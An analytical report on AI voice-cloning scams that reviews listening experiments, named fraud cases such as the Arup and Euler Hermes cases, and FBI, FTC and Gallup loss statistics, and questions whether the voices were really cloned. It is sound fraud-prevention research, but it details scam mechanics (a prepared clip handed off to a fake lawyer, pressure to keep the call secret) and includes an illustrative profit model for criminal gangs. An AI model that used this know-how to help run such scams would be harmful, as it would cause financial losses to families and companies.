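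*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* studied pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated recordings and clones of themselves and their friends, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings. People who knew the speaker rated the clones the same as the recordings or lower, and gave higher ratings to clones that sounded more like the speaker. Familiarity therefore seems to make people more sensitive to a poor copy. But the experiment measured impressions rather than whether listeners were fooled, and a clone that sounds a little less warm than a friend may still pass for that friend. The 83 per cent figure is not an estimate of a parent's chance of being fooled, which could be higher or lower.

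### From a clip to a phone call

Real calls differ from these experiments in ways that can make listeners either easier or harder to fool. A traditional phone line discards sound above roughly 3,400 hertz, which hides some of a clone's flaws but also some of what makes a voice recognisable. A frightened parent may pay little attention to the sound of the voice. Barrington and colleagues point out that their volunteers had nothing else to attend to, so people in real situations may be easier to fool.

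On the other hand, a fraudster impersonating a relative has to hold a conversation. He may not know the name of the family dog, and his software may pause too long before answering. The person he calls can also hang up and ring the relative's usual number, while a volunteer in a listening test can only click "real" or "fake".

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) is the closest simulation of a family emergency scam. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person lent their voice for cloning and the other received a scam call in that voice, apparently from a number they trusted. The familiar voice and number were highly persuasive together, and the only immediate defence participants could think of was a family code word. The experiment can show that the deception works on some people, but seven recipients are too few to give a useful success rate. Much of the effect may also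 have come from the trusted number rather than the voice.

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,100 American adults, each of whom heard or read a scam call. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5 per cent said they would comply or were unsure. This share was highest, at 36 per cent, for a cloned voice posing as a sister in distress. However, the voice belonged to a stranger, so participants had to imagine that it was their sister's. They also knew they were taking part in a survey and had no money at stake.

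The same survey gives a reason to doubt that the cloned voice was what persuaded them. A human caller asking for a donation got 32.6 per cent compliance, nearly as much as the cloned sister, and a human caller with a story about the police and a grandmother got 24.1 per cent. The caller's perceived persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else Heiding and colleagues measured. They conclude that the main danger at present is cheap automation, and that AI callers have no special power to persuade.

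Automated callers can already carry a live conversation well enough to get information. In a role-play experiment, software with a synthetic voice called 240 volunteers who were acting as a company secretary, and tried to obtain a password, a social security number or the chief executive's phone number. It succeeded with 124 of them, or 52 per cent. It got the information from 46 of the 60 volunteers told only to be professional, and from 20 of the 60 told that the company had already suffered such attacks and that they must protect its information. The information was invented and the volunteers lost nothing by giving it away, so real secretaries might be more careful. The caller also posed as people whose voices the secretary had no reason to know, so its success did not depend on cloning.

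The best comparison for behaviour outside a simulation predates cheap voice cloning. In March 2017, researchers at Arizona State University rang 3,000 people without warning and played automated messages asking for the last four digits of their social security number. ASU Now's *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) reported that 3.7 per cent possibly entered them. The figure was 10.33 per cent for the most effective version, which seemed to come from inside the recipient's workplace and mentioned an approaching payday. A plausible number and a well-chosen story thus raised the response to nearly three times the average without imitating anybody's voice.

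None of these experiments measures what share of unsuspecting people would send money to a caller using a relative's cloned voice. To measure what cloning adds, researchers would also have to make the same calls without it, using an impostor who cries and claims to be the relative. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve either kind of call.

### When the capability arrived

In a 2018 report on technology plausible within five years, Brundage and colleagues suggested that synthetic voices could become indistinguishable from real ones. In brief clips of strangers, they were very nearly indistinguishable by October 2024, when Lavan and colleagues ran their experiments, about twenty months after the five years ended. The capability may have arrived earlier, because an experiment shows only that a tool was good enough by the time it was tested. Speech from the software that Mai and colleagues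 tested in 2023 was still clearly distinguishable from real speech, but better systems may already have existed.

Around 2019, Lyu predicted that software would be able to say anything in a chosen person's voice within "a couple years". Google's system could already do a rough version of this in 2018, so whether he was right depends on how good the copy had to be. If most strangers had to accept it as the same person, the first good evidence that clones met that standard is the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, published in 2025. People who expected convincing clones were right, and their timing was off by a few years at most.

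There is less evidence that a clone can fool a close relative while answering questions live, the ability a fraudster would most want. Current software is fast enough for a conversation, but the main listening experiments used prerecorded clips, and *You Creep! It Really Worked!* tested only seven people. The grandparent scams of 2018 had already shown that fraudsters didn't need a clone that good.

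## Where a cloned voice changes the steps of a fraud

Criminals can avoid the difficulty of a live conversation by using the cloned voice for only a few seconds. Kamil Malinka of Brno University of Technology described the usual routine in an article by VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet. The victim hears a short, emotional recording in a loved one's cloned voice, prepared in advance, and then a "lawyer" or "police officer" takes over the call. This second speaker can answer questions in his own voice because the victim doesn't know what he should sound like.

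A cloned voice helps with one step of a fraud that has several. The criminal has to choose a target, make contact, establish an identity, apply pressure, get the payment and move the money out of reach. If any step fails, he gets nothing, so a better voice increases his takings only as far as the other steps allow.

### From choosing a target to moving the money

Cloning makes it harder to choose a target. The callers of 2018 could ring almost anyone of the right age and wait to hear a grandson's name. A criminal using a clone needs a recording of a particular person, and must know who that person's mother or grandmother is and how to reach her. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, warns that scammers exploit the information and audio that families post on social media. The scammer still has to match the recording to the relative. Companies are easier to target because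 their executives speak in public and their positions are publicly known. In January 2024, fraudsters took HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) from the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup. Police said the fraudsters had found video and audio of the people they impersonated on YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

A clone doesn't get anyone to pick up the phone or open a message. The Arup fraud began with what looked like a phishing message about a secret transaction, according to Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’*. In May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, lost $5,400 to a man who said a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He called from a number with her own area code, she recalled in Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026).

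Cloning helps a fraudster most when he is trying to pass as someone else. A caller using his own voice has to explain why he sounds wrong, and a clone removes that problem with very little effort. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) cites a Consumer Reports assessment of six cloning products. Four of them let researchers copy a voice from public audio after only ticking a box to say they had the right to.

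In large corporate frauds, the voice is only part of the false identity. In January 2020, a caller who sounded like a company's director told one of its branch managers that the company was about to acquire another business. The manager also received emails that seemed to come from the director and a lawyer, "Martin Zelner", and a letter authorising Zelner to act. The call, emails and letter persuaded the manager to transfer $35 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application of the United States for an Order for a Commissioner’s Appointment* (2021). Al Shouk (2023), in *Dubai Police arrest gang accused of using AI to steal $36m*, describes a gang that hacked a company's email to intercept messages between its chief executive and its branches. A fraudster would need to read those messages to know which false order would seem normal.

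In family scams, a stranger often applies most of the pressure. In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, heard what she took to be her daughter sobbing about a car crash. A man posing as the daughter's lawyer then demanded $15,000 in cash for bail. He told Brightwell not to tell the bank what the money was for, saying it might affect her daughter's credit, according to WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025). AARP, an American organisation for older people, explains that scammers plead for secrecy so that the victim won't check the story. A familiar voice in distress probably makes such orders harder to resist, but people also obeyed them before voice cloning.

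With a cloned voice, a fraudster can pose as an employee's boss and apply pressure over the phone. In March 2019, a caller who sounded like the head of a German energy group told the head of its British subsidiary to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within an hour. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) first reported the case. *An AI first*, a Washington Post article carried by the Daily Herald, added that some thieves excuse odd sounds or slow replies by saying they are in a lift, in a car or rushing for a flight.

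The victim must then be able to pay. Brightwell withdrew cash and gave it to a driver who came to her house. Del Mastro's caller demanded $20,000 but got $5,400, which she wired to Mexico from several places. In a company, the limit is what one employee can send without a second signature, and the Arup employee made 15 transfers. A voice that has worked once may not work again. The caller in the British case rang back the same day for another payment, but the director had become suspicious because a promised refund had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. He phoned his real boss, and while they were talking the impostor rang again.

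Cloning a voice does not help thieves hide the money afterwards. The thieves moved the €220,000 through Hungary and Mexico before scattering it. Emirati investigators counted at least 17 defendants in the $35 million case. The Dubai gang moved its money between many accounts and through specialised transfer companies. Police arrested 43 people and said they had recovered the funds, so a fraud that fully deceives its victim can still end with little or no loss.

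### When a clone is worth the trouble

The uplift from cloning is the difference between two products:

uplift = (attempts × success rate × average loss, with cloning) − (attempts × success rate × average loss, without cloning)

An attempt succeeds if the victim pays, and the average loss is the average amount that paying victims do not recover. The second product covers what the same criminals would have done if cloning had not existed. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

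| Illustrative case | Attempts | Success rate | Average loss | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family scam, human callers, no cloning | 10,000 | 0.5% | $6,000 | $300,000 |
| Family scam, human callers, cloning | 3,000 | 1.5% | $6,000 | $270,000 |
| Family scam, automated, no cloning | 30,000 | 0.5% | $6,000 | $900,000 |
| Family scam, automated, cloning | 30,000 | 1.5% | $6,000 | $2,700,000 |
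| Corporate fraud, no cloning | 1 | 2% | $20 million | $400,000 |
| Corporate fraud, cloning | 1 | 5% | $20 million | $1,000,000 |

Cloning triples the success rate of the family scam, but a gang that uses human callers takes $30,000 less with it than without it. Finding a recording and matching it to a relative takes so long that the gang makes only 3,000 calls instead of 10,000. It would need to make at least 3,334 calls to earn more from cloning than from callers who sob instead. If software does the research and the dialling, the gang can make 30,000 calls and take $2.7 million. The same software without cloning would bring in $900,000, so the uplift from cloning is $1.8 million. Automation accounts for the other $600,000 of the gain over human callers without cloning.

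In the mass scam, the result depends mostly on the number of attempts. The clone is equally persuasive whether people or software make the calls, but it is useless when people make them and very profitable when software does. This fits Brundage and colleagues' emphasis on saved labour and Heiding and colleagues' emphasis on cheap automation.

Later stages of the fraud can cancel the gain from cloning. Suppose the gang has enough couriers and bank accounts for only 100 payments a month. Automated calls would produce 150 willing victims without cloning and 450 with it, but in either case the gang could collect from only 100 of them, for a total of $600,000. Cloning would bring in no extra money, although the gang could make fewer calls.

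In a single corporate fraud, the size of the loss matters most because it magnifies a small change in the success rate. When $20 million is at stake, three extra percentage points are worth $600,000 on average. One extra point is worth $200,000 in the corporate fraud and $60 in the family scam, so a criminal can spend weeks preparing to imitate a finance director but only minutes on a grandson. Criminals can't easily multiply corporate attempts, because each needs its own research, and cloning doesn't change how much an employee can send. In the example, 95 attempts in 100 still bring in nothing. One success can therefore make up most of a small country's losses for the year, and a jump in annual losses may be very weak evidence of how often criminals try.

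Nobody knows the real success rates, but two of the corporate cases suggest that impersonation can change the outcome. Arshad writes that the Arup employee suspected phishing until he joined a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues. The British director called his instructions "rather strange" in an email, but the voice was so lifelike that he felt he had to obey. In both cases a written request alone might well have failed. But the Arup employee also saw familiar faces, so we can't credit the voices alone for changing his mind. The British case shows that a convincing voice can make someone follow instructions he finds strange, whether the voice comes from software or a good mimic.

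### Who established that the voices were synthetic

The best evidence of cloning would be an expert analysis of the recorded call, or cloned audio found on a suspect's computer. The published accounts of the five best-known cases contain neither. The grades below reflect who attributed the call to cloning and how they explained that conclusion.

| Case | Money sent | Who attributed it to AI | Published basis | Grade |
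|---|---|---|---|---|
| British energy subsidiary, 2019 | €220,000 | The company's insurer | The victim recognised the voice; an insurance expert tested similar software | Weak |
| Company in a UAE investigation, 2020 | $35 million | Emirati investigators | One sentence in a US court filing | Weak to moderate |
| Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | About $25 million | Hong Kong police | An explanation of how the fraudsters made the meeting | Moderate |
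| Sharon Brightwell, Florida, 2025 | $15,000 | The victim and her family | She recognised the voice | Not established |
| Deborah Del Mastro, California, 2026 | $5,400 | The victim and news reports | She recognised the voice | Not established |

Hong Kong's police gave the fullest explanation. According to *LCQ9*, a written reply from the Hong Kong government to a legislator in June 2024, they believed that the fraudsters had made the Arup meeting from public clips of the executive and recorded it in advance, with no interaction with the employee. The false finance chief gave an instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further orders by instant message. At least some of this detail depends on the memory of the employee, who, The Standard reported, recalled the "CFO" spending most of the time on instructions and leaving in a hurry. The government's reply mentions no technical analysis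 of the meeting, and the case was still open. But faking several familiar people on video would be hard without software, so the evidence that the fraudsters used it is stronger here than in a case that depends on a telephone call.

Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). He noted that nobody had broken into the firm's systems and that people had always deceived one another for gain. Out of curiosity, he spent about 45 minutes making a live deepfake of himself with open-source software, and the result "wasn't particularly convincing".

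The account of the British case came from the insurer, Euler Hermes. Its fraud expert, Rüdiger Kirsch, told The Wall Street Journal that he believed the criminals had used commercial software. He had tried one product on his own voice and thought the copy sounded real. His test is evidence that such software could imitate a voice convincingly, but not that the thieves used it. Euler Hermes did not know which program they had used, and nobody had recorded the call. The police investigation ended without identifying a suspect.

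The date is another reason for doubt. The impostor spoke to the director more than once in March 2019, and it was unclear whether he had software that could respond to questions. In 2018, Google's researchers got only a rough likeness from five seconds of speech. Criminals could have used a longer recording and a better program, but a human mimic with a German accent fits the published facts about as well. The security company Symantec said at the time that it had found at least three cases of thieves mimicking executives' voices. It didn't name the victims, so nobody outside the company can check whether the thieves used software.

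In the $35 million case, the U.S. Department of Justice asked a court to help it get American bank records for the United Arab Emirates. Its filing repeats the Emirati finding that the defendants had used "deep voice" technology to simulate the director, but doesn't explain how investigators knew. They may have had good evidence that the department didn't need to include in a request about two transfers worth about $416,000. Dubai Police also didn't explain how they knew when they announced the arrests in the $36 million case. With 43 suspects in custody, they could have had confessions or seized equipment, but the announcement mentions only luxury cars and expensive artworks.

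Later accounts of these cases are often more definite than the originals, and sometimes wrong. Forbes, which found the court filing, called the 2020 fraud a "bank heist", although the person deceived was a company's branch manager. In a table of voice-cloning incidents, *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) lists the victim as a "UAE bank" and reports the filing's 17 defendants as 17 wire transfers. It also concludes from the Arup fraud that criminals can fake "liveness cues", the signs that a person on screen is present and responding. But according to the police, the people on the Arup call never responded to the employee.

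The attribution to AI is weakest in the two family cases. FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter* mentions AI in its headline, but the article relied on an interview with Brightwell, and detectives had not publicly confirmed that AI was used. Brightwell believed that the scammers might have taken her daughter's voice from social media videos. WFLA reported that the caller's telephone number looked like her daughter's, but FOX 13 reported that the caller had to explain why she was using a different one.

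Incident databases then record cases from news coverage of this kind. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose entry *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025) classes the Brightwell case as an AI incident. The reason it gives for one of the linked articles is that the article "explicitly states" that the scammers had cloned the voice. Ten articles based on the same interview would provide no more evidence than one. The AI Incident Database's *Scammers Reportedly Used AI-Cloned Daughter's Voice to Defraud Bay Area Mother* is more careful about Del Mastro's case, using "reportedly" throughout. Police in Martinez were investigating her case, but none of the reports names anyone who had established that the voice was synthetic.

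### Why a victim's certainty is weak evidence

Del Mastro (2026) wrote "IT WAS HER VOICE" in *The Worst Day of My Life*, her testimony to the US Senate, and Brightwell told WFLA, "I know my daughter's cry." There is no reason to doubt either woman's sincerity, but sincere recognition does not establish that a voice was cloned. The grandparents in the FTC's 2018 account also believed they were speaking to their grandchildren, and those callers used their own voices.

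The caller can shape what the victim expects to hear. Before Del Mastro heard the crying voice, the man on the phone said he had her daughter and asked whether she had panic attacks. He may have researched the family, or he may have been guessing. The question could have given Del Mastro a reason to hear any frightened young woman as her daughter and to ignore anything unfamiliar in the voice. She later described what she heard as her daughter having a panic attack. The man quickly cut the voice off, so she had little time to compare it with her memory of her daughter's voice.

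People can also mistake one real voice for another in much calmer conditions, as some listeners in *VIPBench* did when comparing strangers' voices. A mother would surely do better with her daughter's normal speech, but it is much less clear that she would do better with a few seconds of sobbing over the phone.

A victim's certainty about the voice is weak evidence that it was cloned, because most people who paid were convinced whether they heard a clone or an actor. Those who had doubts are more likely to have hung up. Suppose that, of 1,000 victims who paid, 200 heard a clone and 800 heard an actor. If 95 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second say they were certain, then 190 of the certain victims heard a clone and 640 heard an actor. A certain victim therefore has a 23 per cent chance of having heard a clone, only slightly higher than the 20 per cent chance for victims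 in general.

Victims also have to make sense of the call afterwards. Brightwell and Del Mastro both learned that their daughters had been at work. In 2014, someone in that position would probably have concluded that an actor had fooled her. By 2025, she could have read many warnings about voice cloning, which would naturally explain a voice that seemed unmistakable. That explanation may be correct, since the software was good enough by then and a short prepared recording would have sufficed.

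A victim's account would be stronger evidence of cloning if the voice had talked for several minutes and answered unexpected questions. A recording would be better still, because a forensic examiner could compare it with the relative's real speech, though examiners miss some clones.

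## What complaint records and population surveys count

National fraud totals rest largely on testimony like Brightwell's and Del Mastro's. A victim describes what happened, and an agency assigns the description to a category. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* contains the bureau's first count of complaints that refer to artificial intelligence. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million. They made up 2.2 per cent of the 1,008,597 complaints about all internet crime and 4.3 per cent of the $20.877 billion in losses.

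### The FBI's AI label

| IC3 complaints, 2025 | Number | Loss | Share of all IC3 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crimes | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | 100% |
| AI-related, total | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |
| AI-related investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 3.0% |
| AI-related business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 0.14% |
| AI-related confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 0.09% |
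| AI-related extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 0.01% |
| Distress scams | Not given | Over $5 million | 0.02% |

Investment fraud makes up 71 per cent of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once and to create fake endorsements with celebrities' faces and voices. Some of those endorsements must involve voice cloning, but they are a different harm from the impersonation fraud that most of the warnings described, in which the scammer poses as someone the victim knows or has to obey. IC3 gives no separate figure for the endorsements.

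The BEC figure is small for a crime with such famous examples. The 135 complaints account for $30.3 million, or 1 per cent, of the $3.05 billion that IC3 recorded for all BEC. One fraud the size of Arup's would make up most of the $30.3 million. The FBI mentions both chatbot-written emails and cloned voices under this heading but does not separate them.

The AI-related losses do not fall especially heavily on older people either. Complainants aged 60 and over suffered 39 per cent of them, compared with 37 per cent of losses to internet crime in general.

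IC3 gives a complaint the descriptor "AI Related", a tag used alongside its crime type, if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but nobody has to examine a recording or establish that the criminal used AI. The tag would seem to cover a complaint from someone who lost money to a bogus fund that advertised an "AI trading robot", even if a person wrote the whole advertisement. It would leave out a complaint from a grandfather who heard a perfect voice clone but didn't mention AI.

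The descriptor was new in 2025. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* lists cryptocurrency as its only descriptor, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the $893 million. The 2025 descriptor also has no subdivision for voice cloning.

The closest figure for cloned voices covers family emergency scams, which the FBI treats as a kind of confidence fraud. After describing scams in which cloning software mimics a loved one in distress, the FBI says victims "claimed losses over $5 million in 2025 to distress scams". This could mean all distress scams or only those whose victims mentioned AI. The sentence appears in a chapter on AI, just after a figure for confidence scams "with a likely AI-nexus", which suggests the narrower meaning, but its wording doesn't limit the figure to AI cases. For 2024, the FBI put losses to all emergency scams, with or without AI, at $2.7 million from 357 complaints.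 The AI cases of 2025 therefore cost nearly twice as much as all emergency scams the year before if the $5 million covers only AI cases; otherwise, cloned voices account for an unknown part of it. Either way, the sum is only about 24 cents in every $1,000 of losses recorded by IC3.

Some cloned-voice cases may be counted under other categories, because IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type. A fake kidnapping like the one that cost Del Mastro $5,400 fits the definition of extortion, which covers threats of physical harm. But losses from all AI-related extortion came to $2.9 million, so moving those cases would change the totals little.

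The crime-type figures for AI-related complaints add up to 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million in losses, which is 8,868 complaints and $94.8 million short of the totals. IC3's tables for all crime also fall short, listing only 768,452 of the 1,008,597 complaints but about 97 per cent of the losses. The most likely explanation is that many complaints have no listed crime type and that most of these involve little or no money. The FBI doesn't give this explanation, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the AI descriptor becomes available only after someone has selected a crime type.

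The tables also disagree on losses from complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency. The AI tables give $658.7 million, and the cryptocurrency tables give $741.6 million. If the same omission caused this gap and the missing $94.8 million, cryptocurrency cases account for about $83 million of the missing amount, which leaves about $12 million for everything else. The missing amount is therefore unlikely to include a large sum lost to scams that cloned a relative's voice, unless the victims paid in cryptocurrency.

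### Family impostor reports before and after cheap cloning

A single year of complaints labeled as involving AI cannot show whether voice cloning made fraud worse. A better test is to track reports of a type of fraud that cloning should have made easier, whether or not the victims mentioned AI. If cloned voices had caused a wave of family emergency scams, reports of people posing as relatives should have risen from roughly 2023, as the software became cheap and convincing.

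The FTC's Consumer Sentinel Network, a database for law enforcement, has a category for this. The database combines reports made to the FTC with reports from police forces, government agencies and organisations such as the Better Business Bureau. The table's 2021 figures come from the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2023*, and the rest come from the *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025).

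| Year | Family and friend impostors | Business impostors | Government impostors | All impostor scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 36,264 | 399,225 | 396,551 | 995,480 |
| 2022 | 37,340 | 399,753 | 197,496 | 761,775 |
| 2023 | 33,759 | 475,110 | 228,202 | 856,248 |
| 2024 | 34,377 | 450,104 | 265,975 | 845,806 |

In 2023, the FTC warned that scammers were cloning relatives' voices. Reports of family and friend impostors fell by 10 per cent that year and rose slightly in 2024, for a fall of 8 per cent over the two years. Over the same period, reports of business impostors rose by 13 per cent and reports of government impostors rose by 35 per cent, although there were more government impostor reports in 2021 than in 2024.

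The frauds that grew were mostly ones in which the victim doesn't know what the caller should sound like. The FTC found that among people aged 60 and over, individual losses of more than $100,000 to business and government impostors rose from a combined $55 million in 2020 to $445 million in 2024. According to the FTC (2026), reports of government impostors rose by another 40 per cent in 2025, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which don't involve a voice.

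These figures count reports, however, and losses can rise while the number of reports stays flat. Reported losses to all fraud rose by 25 per cent in 2024, to $12.5 billion, while the number of fraud reports stayed at about 2.6 million. The FTC explained that a larger share of the people who reported a fraud had lost money to it, 38 per cent compared with 27 per cent the year before. Reported losses rose by about another quarter in 2025, to about $16 billion (FTC, 2026). According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official told Congress that part of the longer rise came from a sharp increase in reports of losses of $100,000 or more. Losses to family impostors could also rise without an increase in reports if voice cloning led more of the people who got such calls to send money, or led them to send more.

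The data books give no losses for family and friend impostors, so they can't settle this. They contain no update to the FTC's figure of $41 million for the year to October 2018. No one can now re-examine the complaints behind that figure, because Sentinel deletes reports more than five years old.

IC3's figures are weak evidence of a rise in losses. If the $5 million for 2025 covers all distress scams, reported losses from these scams nearly doubled from $2.7 million in 2024, while losses reported to IC3 for all crime grew by 26 per cent. But the sums are so small that a dozen victims losing $200,000 each would account for the whole increase, and two years of data are too few to establish a trend.

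The National Consumers League, which runs the website Fraud.org, keeps a third, much smaller record. Its *Top Ten Scams of 2025* (2026) covers 1,376 complaints, of which 1.62 per cent, or about 22, concerned family and friend impostors, with a median loss of $434. The league reports that the category's share of all complaints fell by 1.27 per cent from 2024, though the number of complaints may not have fallen. Among victims whom the scammer first contacted offline, which includes by telephone, the share rose by 169 per cent and the median loss was $4,950. These figures rest on roughly 15 complaints, so they are weak evidence of the predicted wave. The league suggests that AI, including cloned voices, probably helped to drive a surge in phishing, yet the share of complaints about family and friend impostors, where a familiar voice matters most, barely changed.

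Sentinel's is by far the largest of these records, and it is evidence against a surge in family impostor scams up to 2024. It is much weaker evidence of how many of those scams used a cloned voice. Suppose that cloned calls produced 10,000 of the 34,377 reports in 2024 and none in 2022. Reports of all other family impostors would then have fallen by more than a third in two years, which could happen if the same criminals had switched from acting the part of a distressed relative to using cloning software. Cloning would be common in that case, but it would have added no reports. A flat number of reports is therefore better evidence of low uplift than of low use, and it is evidence of low uplift only if family scams would not have declined without cloning.

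Losses provide a similar test of the business version of the warning. BEC cost IC3's complainants $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. That is a rise of 3 per cent over two years, while losses to all internet crime rose by 67 per cent. BEC's share of the total fell from 24 to 15 per cent, even though IC3's definition expressly covers frauds carried out through telephone numbers and virtual meetings. BEC losses show no surge, though better defences at companies may have offset some of what fraudsters gained from cloning.

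### What victims told Gallup

Complaint records leave out victims who don't complain, but a survey that samples the whole population can reach some of them. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults between 8 January and 18 February 2026. Gallup recruited most of them by dialling random telephone numbers and weighted the answers to match the population. Six per cent said that a scammer had tricked them personally into losing money in 2025.

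Gallup estimated the total loss by multiplying three numbers:

5.8% of adults × 267.2 million adults × $4,371 average loss ≈ $68 billion

That is more than four times the losses reported to the FTC. The first two numbers are fairly reliable, but the average is not. The median loss across all the scams in the survey was $500, so a few very large losses pull the average up. Each respondent represents about 52,000 adults, so one more respondent with a $100,000 loss would add roughly $5 billion to the national total. Gallup's 95 per cent confidence interval for that total is $33 billion to $114 billion.

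The survey missed some losses because Gallup asked only about the most costly scam in each household and left out children and teenagers. But Gallup told respondents to include money they later got back, and about a third of victims recovered at least some. The estimate also depends on people remembering a scam, recognising it as one and describing it accurately, and Gallup did not verify their accounts.

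The Stop Scams Alliance brought together the survey's funders, including JPMorganChase, AT&T, Meta, the dating company Match Group, the foundation of the American Bankers Association, and Feedzai and Netcraft, which sell fraud protection. Gallup says the findings are its own. A large total helps companies that sell protection, but it could also embarrass the banks, telephone networks and social media companies that scammers use. The published questions and method matter more than who funded the survey, and they are ordinary for a survey of this kind.

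Gallup put its AI question to the 472 respondents who said that they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025. Twelve per cent, or between 50 and 60 people, judged that the scam had included AI or a deepfake. The question covered every use of AI, from a chatbot's messages to a fake photograph, so the result does not show how many heard a cloned voice. The 12 per cent is also a share of cases, not of money lost, so taking 12 per cent of $68 billion, about $8 billion, would not give the cost of AI scams.

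Gallup's 12 per cent is still more than five times the 2.2 per cent of IC3 complaints that mention AI. One reason is that IC3's total includes many crimes that are not scams, such as data breaches and harassment. Another is probably that Gallup gave every victim a list that included AI, while a person writing to the FBI has to think of it unprompted. With a prompt, more victims who would otherwise have left AI out will mention it, but more will also guess.

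Victims in the survey reported only 13 per cent of the scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement, including 7 per cent to federal law enforcement agencies such as the FBI. They were much more likely to tell a bank (55 per cent) or a payment app (25 per cent). Among those who reported to nobody, three-quarters thought a report wouldn't help get the money back, and 58 per cent weren't sure where to report.

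### Missed AI and mistaken AI

The FBI believes that its AI figures are too low. This is reasonable, because a message written by a chatbot looks like any other, and in listening tests people accept most good clones as the real speaker. As evidence, the FBI compares the $632 million of investment fraud in which victims mentioned AI with the total for all investment fraud, which exceeded $8 billion. It says the difference demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The comparison doesn't demonstrate this, because the difference would be just as large if criminals had used no AI in the rest of the fraud.

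Victims are also less likely to overlook AI in a distress scam than in an investment scam. An investor who loses his savings on a fake trading site may never wonder whether AI wrote the messages. A mother who paid bail for a daughter who was never arrested will wonder how the caller sounded like her daughter, and cloning is an obvious explanation. Some victims will still conclude that a person imitated the voice, or will leave the voice out of a complaint that is mainly about getting their money back.

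The same search for an explanation can lead victims to blame AI wrongly. In the invented example of 1,000 paying victims, 200 heard a clone but 830 were certain they recognised the voice. If everyone who was certain blamed AI when they complained, the file would contain 830 AI cases, more than four times the true number. Publicity about voice cloning would then raise the count even if criminals used it no more than before.

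IC3's rule about references to AI also includes complaints where AI was part of the sales pitch or played a trivial part in the fraud, and IC3 adds the full loss from each to the total. Some people also file more than once. The FBI removes duplicate losses as far as it can but warns that duplicate complaints may remain.

Counts of AI-assisted fraud as a whole probably miss more cases than they wrongly include, because AI-written text leaves so little evidence that AI was used. For scams that clone a relative's voice, it is unclear which error is larger.

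### Correcting the distress-scam figure

The $5 million figure for distress scams is the best available starting point for estimating how much American families lost to voice cloning in 2025. An estimate should also account for losses that nobody reported to IC3 and for cases in which victims misjudged whether the voice was cloned or didn't mention it.

For the first, the recorded loss has to be divided by the share of lost money that victims report. Dividing $5 million by Gallup's 13 per cent gives $38 million, but that rate includes reports made only to the FTC. The rate for federal law enforcement alone, 7 per cent, gives $71 million. That estimate is probably too high, because victims report large losses more often. They told the FTC or federal authorities about 3 per cent of scams that cost them less than $125, 11 per cent of those that cost $125 to $1,999, and 20 per cent of those that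 cost $2,000 or more. IC3's emergency-scam complaints in 2024 averaged about $7,600, so most of the money belongs in the top group. If federal law enforcement receives the same share of these reports as of reports in general, the rate is 20% × 7/13, or about 11 per cent, and the total loss is about $45 million.

This rate is uncertain because only 59 of Gallup's cases involved a report to the FTC or federal authorities. The FTC's own estimate of fraud against older adults also has a wide range. According to FOX 13 News' *FTC finds spike in reported losses from fraud among seniors*, older people reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, and the agency estimated that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, or 4.2 to 34 times as much. If the same multipliers hold for IC3's complaints, the $5 million would become $21 million to $170 million.

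The second correction depends on what the FBI meant by "distress scams". If the $5 million covers all of them, we must subtract losses to callers who acted the part without a cloned voice. If it covers only cases in which victims mentioned AI, we must add losses from cloned voices that victims didn't recognise as clones.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded loss | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
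| Multiplier for unreported losses | 4.2 | 9 | 34 |
| Loss after the first correction | $21 million | $45 million | $170 million |
| What the $5 million covers | All distress scams | AI mentioned | AI mentioned |
| Assumption about clones | One dollar in five went to a caller with a clone | Half of the losses to clones carry the AI label | One-fifth of the losses to clones carry the AI label |
| Loss to cloned voices | $4 million | $90 million | $850 million |

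Nobody has measured the shares in the fifth row. The one-fifth in the high case is roughly the ratio of IC3's 2.2 per cent to Gallup's 12 per cent, and using it assumes that the whole difference comes from complainants failing to mention AI. The middle and high cases also assume that everyone who mentioned a clone was right. If half of them had heard an actor instead, the middle estimate would drop to $45 million.

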